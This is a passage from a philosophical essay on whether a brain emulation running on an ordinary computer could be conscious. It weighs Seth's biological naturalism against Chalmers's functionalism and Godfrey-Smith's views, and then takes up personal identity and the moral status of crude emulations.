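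Seth also offers a positive argument, which starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and that what a person perceives is the brain's best guess about what caused that input. Many of these predictions concern the body and help to regulate it, and Seth thinks they produce emotions and the basic feeling of being alive. On his account, this regulation continues down to single cells, which rebuild their own parts and maintain their own boundaries. Seth connects these ideas through the free energy principle, the theory that living things persist by minimising a quantity related to surprise.

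Seth separates two versions of the view. In the weaker version, consciousness depends on functions that perhaps only living things can carry out, such as continuous electric fields or very precise timing. The function is still distinct from the material, so another material might also work. In the stronger version, the material either is part of the function, as food is part of digestion, or matters in its own right. Seth leans towards the stronger version but accepts that he may be "wrong altogether".

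Several responses dispute the link between consciousness and prediction. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees that biology matters but rejects the argument from prediction, because an animal can act successfully without making its sensory input more predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live for decades in his den with few surprises, but to mate he has to go out and face many. A coral releases its eggs and sperm into the sea and never finds out whether the timing was right. *Steam-engine naturalism* also objects to using predictive theories of consciousness to rule out artificial consciousness.

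Other responses question whether consciousness requires life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. These objections count more against the stronger version, because if a machine could have the relevant properties without being alive, life itself would not matter.

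### More detail, or no model at all

People who say that an emulation needs "more than the connectome" may mean that a model of the connectome alone leaves out something important, such as neuropeptides or changing sodium levels, in which case a builder can add variables until the model works. Or they may mean that no model on an ordinary computer would be conscious, however many variables it had.

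Seth uses a rainstorm to explain the second claim. A computer can simulate one in great detail, but nothing inside the computer gets wet. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Both are right, because getting wet requires water and adding only requires the right relation between inputs and outputs. The comparison can't settle whether consciousness is more like getting wet or more like adding. Chalmers's argument gives a reason to think it is more like adding, while the rainstorm illustrates Seth's claim without supporting it.

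| View | What consciousness requires | Could an emulation on an ordinary computer be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | The brain's organisation, in enough detail to fix its behaviour | Yes |
| Godfrey-Smith | Activity physically similar to a brain's, including its large-scale rhythms | Probably not, but more brain-like hardware might be |
| Seth, weaker version | Functions that only some materials can carry out | Nothing guarantees it |
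| Seth, stronger version | Living material | No |
| Integrated information theory | The right physical pattern of cause and effect, in any material | No, but differently built hardware could be |

Integrated information theory, which Seth also describes, requires certain physical connections in the machine, whether or not the machine is alive. A better description of the brain would not help meet this requirement. Orchestrated objective reduction also has a hardware requirement, because it involves gravitational collapse.

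If any of the last four views is right, a conscious emulation would need a different kind of machine, or perhaps living tissue. Simulating more proteins on a conventional computer would not make the emulation conscious. These views are therefore poor reasons to choose level 8 over level 5 on such a computer, although someone building special hardware would still need to know which processes the hardware must reproduce physically.

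The weaker version of Seth's view suggests a useful measurement. Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether adding small-scale detail to a system's large-scale variables improves predictions of its future. Seth proposes using these tests to find out how far a brain's activity can be separated from its fine structure. A clear separation would undermine the claim that brain function is inseparable from its material, but it would not refute the view that the material matters in its own right.

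### A mechanism that never changes behaviour

If some process in neurons made no difference to anything a person did or said, or would do or say in any circumstances, it would also make no difference to what people said about their experiences, or to the judgements behind those reports. It could still matter to consciousness, because behaviour is only evidence of experience, but it is hard to see how anybody could find out whether it did.

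Some theories identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field. An emulation could replace this field with a rule that adjusts each neuron's voltage by the right amount, and would then behave correctly without such a field. Changing the field in a person's brain and hearing them describe a different experience would not show that consciousness needs the real field. A different description requires neurons to fire differently, and the emulation would already have to reproduce that effect to behave correctly. A theory that explained human experience exceptionally well might still indirectly justify the claim that the real field is needed.

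Godfrey-Smith avoids this problem by holding that the processes he cares about do alter behaviour, if only slightly. But then an emulation would have to include their effects anyway to pass a strict enough test of its behaviour. So worries about consciousness add little to the list of things a model should contain, and mostly concern whether a model is the right kind of thing to be conscious.

### Noise, turnover and drugs

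People stay conscious through large disturbances to their brain chemistry, which is good evidence against some claims that consciousness depends on fine detail. A mild fever changes the speed of every ion channel in the brain, yet people with one still have ordinary experiences. Consciousness therefore can't depend on exact timing to a fraction of a millisecond, though the relative timing of events might matter. The positions of individual molecules can't matter much either, because thermal motion constantly rearranges them.

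Chalmers argues that if experience depended on low-level details as well as organisation, a person's experience of colour might shift all the time as those details changed, without the person noticing. He sees no principled reason why silicon should affect experience when the brain's own molecular changes do not.

Protein turnover leaves open whether consciousness depends on the kinds of molecules in a neuron. A neuron replaces its proteins with more of the same kind, so turnover shows only that the particular molecules don't matter. Seth thinks turnover even supports the view that consciousness depends on biology, because the constant rebuilding is part of what makes a cell alive.

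Drug experiments provide similarly limited evidence. Rats stay conscious on a drug that acts on microtubules, and the anaesthetic isoflurane works mainly through currents that a model can represent. But most of the brain's biological processes continue in every such experiment, so the results can show which variables a model may leave out, but not whether a system with no living parts would be conscious.

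Both sides could be partly right on a view that Cao's notes quote from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. It may be that living cells are crucial to how a nervous system works, but that the patterns that matter stay the same as the cells vary, like the spiral of a tornado. If so, those patterns would be best described at a coarser scale than the individual cell. Cao doubts that such patterns can exist in other materials as readily as this suggests, but agrees that they would be worth finding.

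### Whether the emulation is the same person

Reproducing a person's memory and character requires different information than producing consciousness. An emulation built from average human parameter values might be conscious without being anyone who had ever lived. A scan could also record everything that distinguishes one person from others, even if nothing run on a computer could be conscious.

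People already survive many of the losses that a scan would cause. Patients can lose their memory of the hours before an injury, and nobody thinks they have become someone else. Moods change with illness, medication and sleep, so an emulation that started with the wrong levels of neuromodulators could still be the same person in a different mood. People also learn differently at 70 than at 20. An emulation with an average learning rule would start with the right memories and then develop differently, but this might change the person no more than ageing does. It would be much harder to argue that someone had survived losing most of a lifetime's memories, or the attachments and values that went with them.

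These comparisons assume that the person carries on in the same brain. Someone who thinks survival requires that continuity will not accept a scanned copy as the same person, however accurate. A builder could also run two separate emulations from one scan, and both would remember the same childhood. More detail doesn't solve this. Chalmers limits the size of the silicon circuit in his switching argument partly because replacing half a brain at once might create a new person.

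### The moral status of a coarse emulation

Many philosophers hold that a being deserves moral consideration if it is conscious, and especially if it can suffer. Under Chalmers's principle, the same organisation is enough for the same experience, but this does not imply that a rougher copy would feel nothing. An emulation too crude to be the original person could therefore still have experiences, and its errors might make them unpleasant. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation without synaptic change to be severely confused.

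Godfrey-Smith thinks there may be no sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, and that moral status is harder to assign if there isn't. He takes seriously the possibility that flies, which have roughly 200,000 neurons, have experiences. The fly brain model by Shiu and colleagues simulates more than half that many neurons in a very simplified form. On Godfrey-Smith's view, the model is a poor candidate for experience because it runs on an ordinary computer. A functionalist has less reason to dismiss it, and would have even less as such models became more complete.

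An accurate human emulation would say that it was conscious, because the original person would have. Both Chalmers and Seth would predict this, so the emulation's claim could not show which of them is right. Acting on the wrong view could do great harm. If Seth is right, people who let a scanner destroy their brains to live on as emulations would die, and their emulations would still say that they had survived. If Chalmers is right, a laboratory that deleted or experimented on emulations might be killing or torturing people.

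Seth also warns about machines that only seem conscious. Caring for them would take attention and resources from people and animals who need help, but treating them cruelly might make us crueller to one another. This problem would be hardest with a good emulation. Builders can reduce the risk without settling whether emulations are conscious. They can test isolated circuits where those are enough, and not start a whole human emulation while animal emulations still show signs of confusion or distress.
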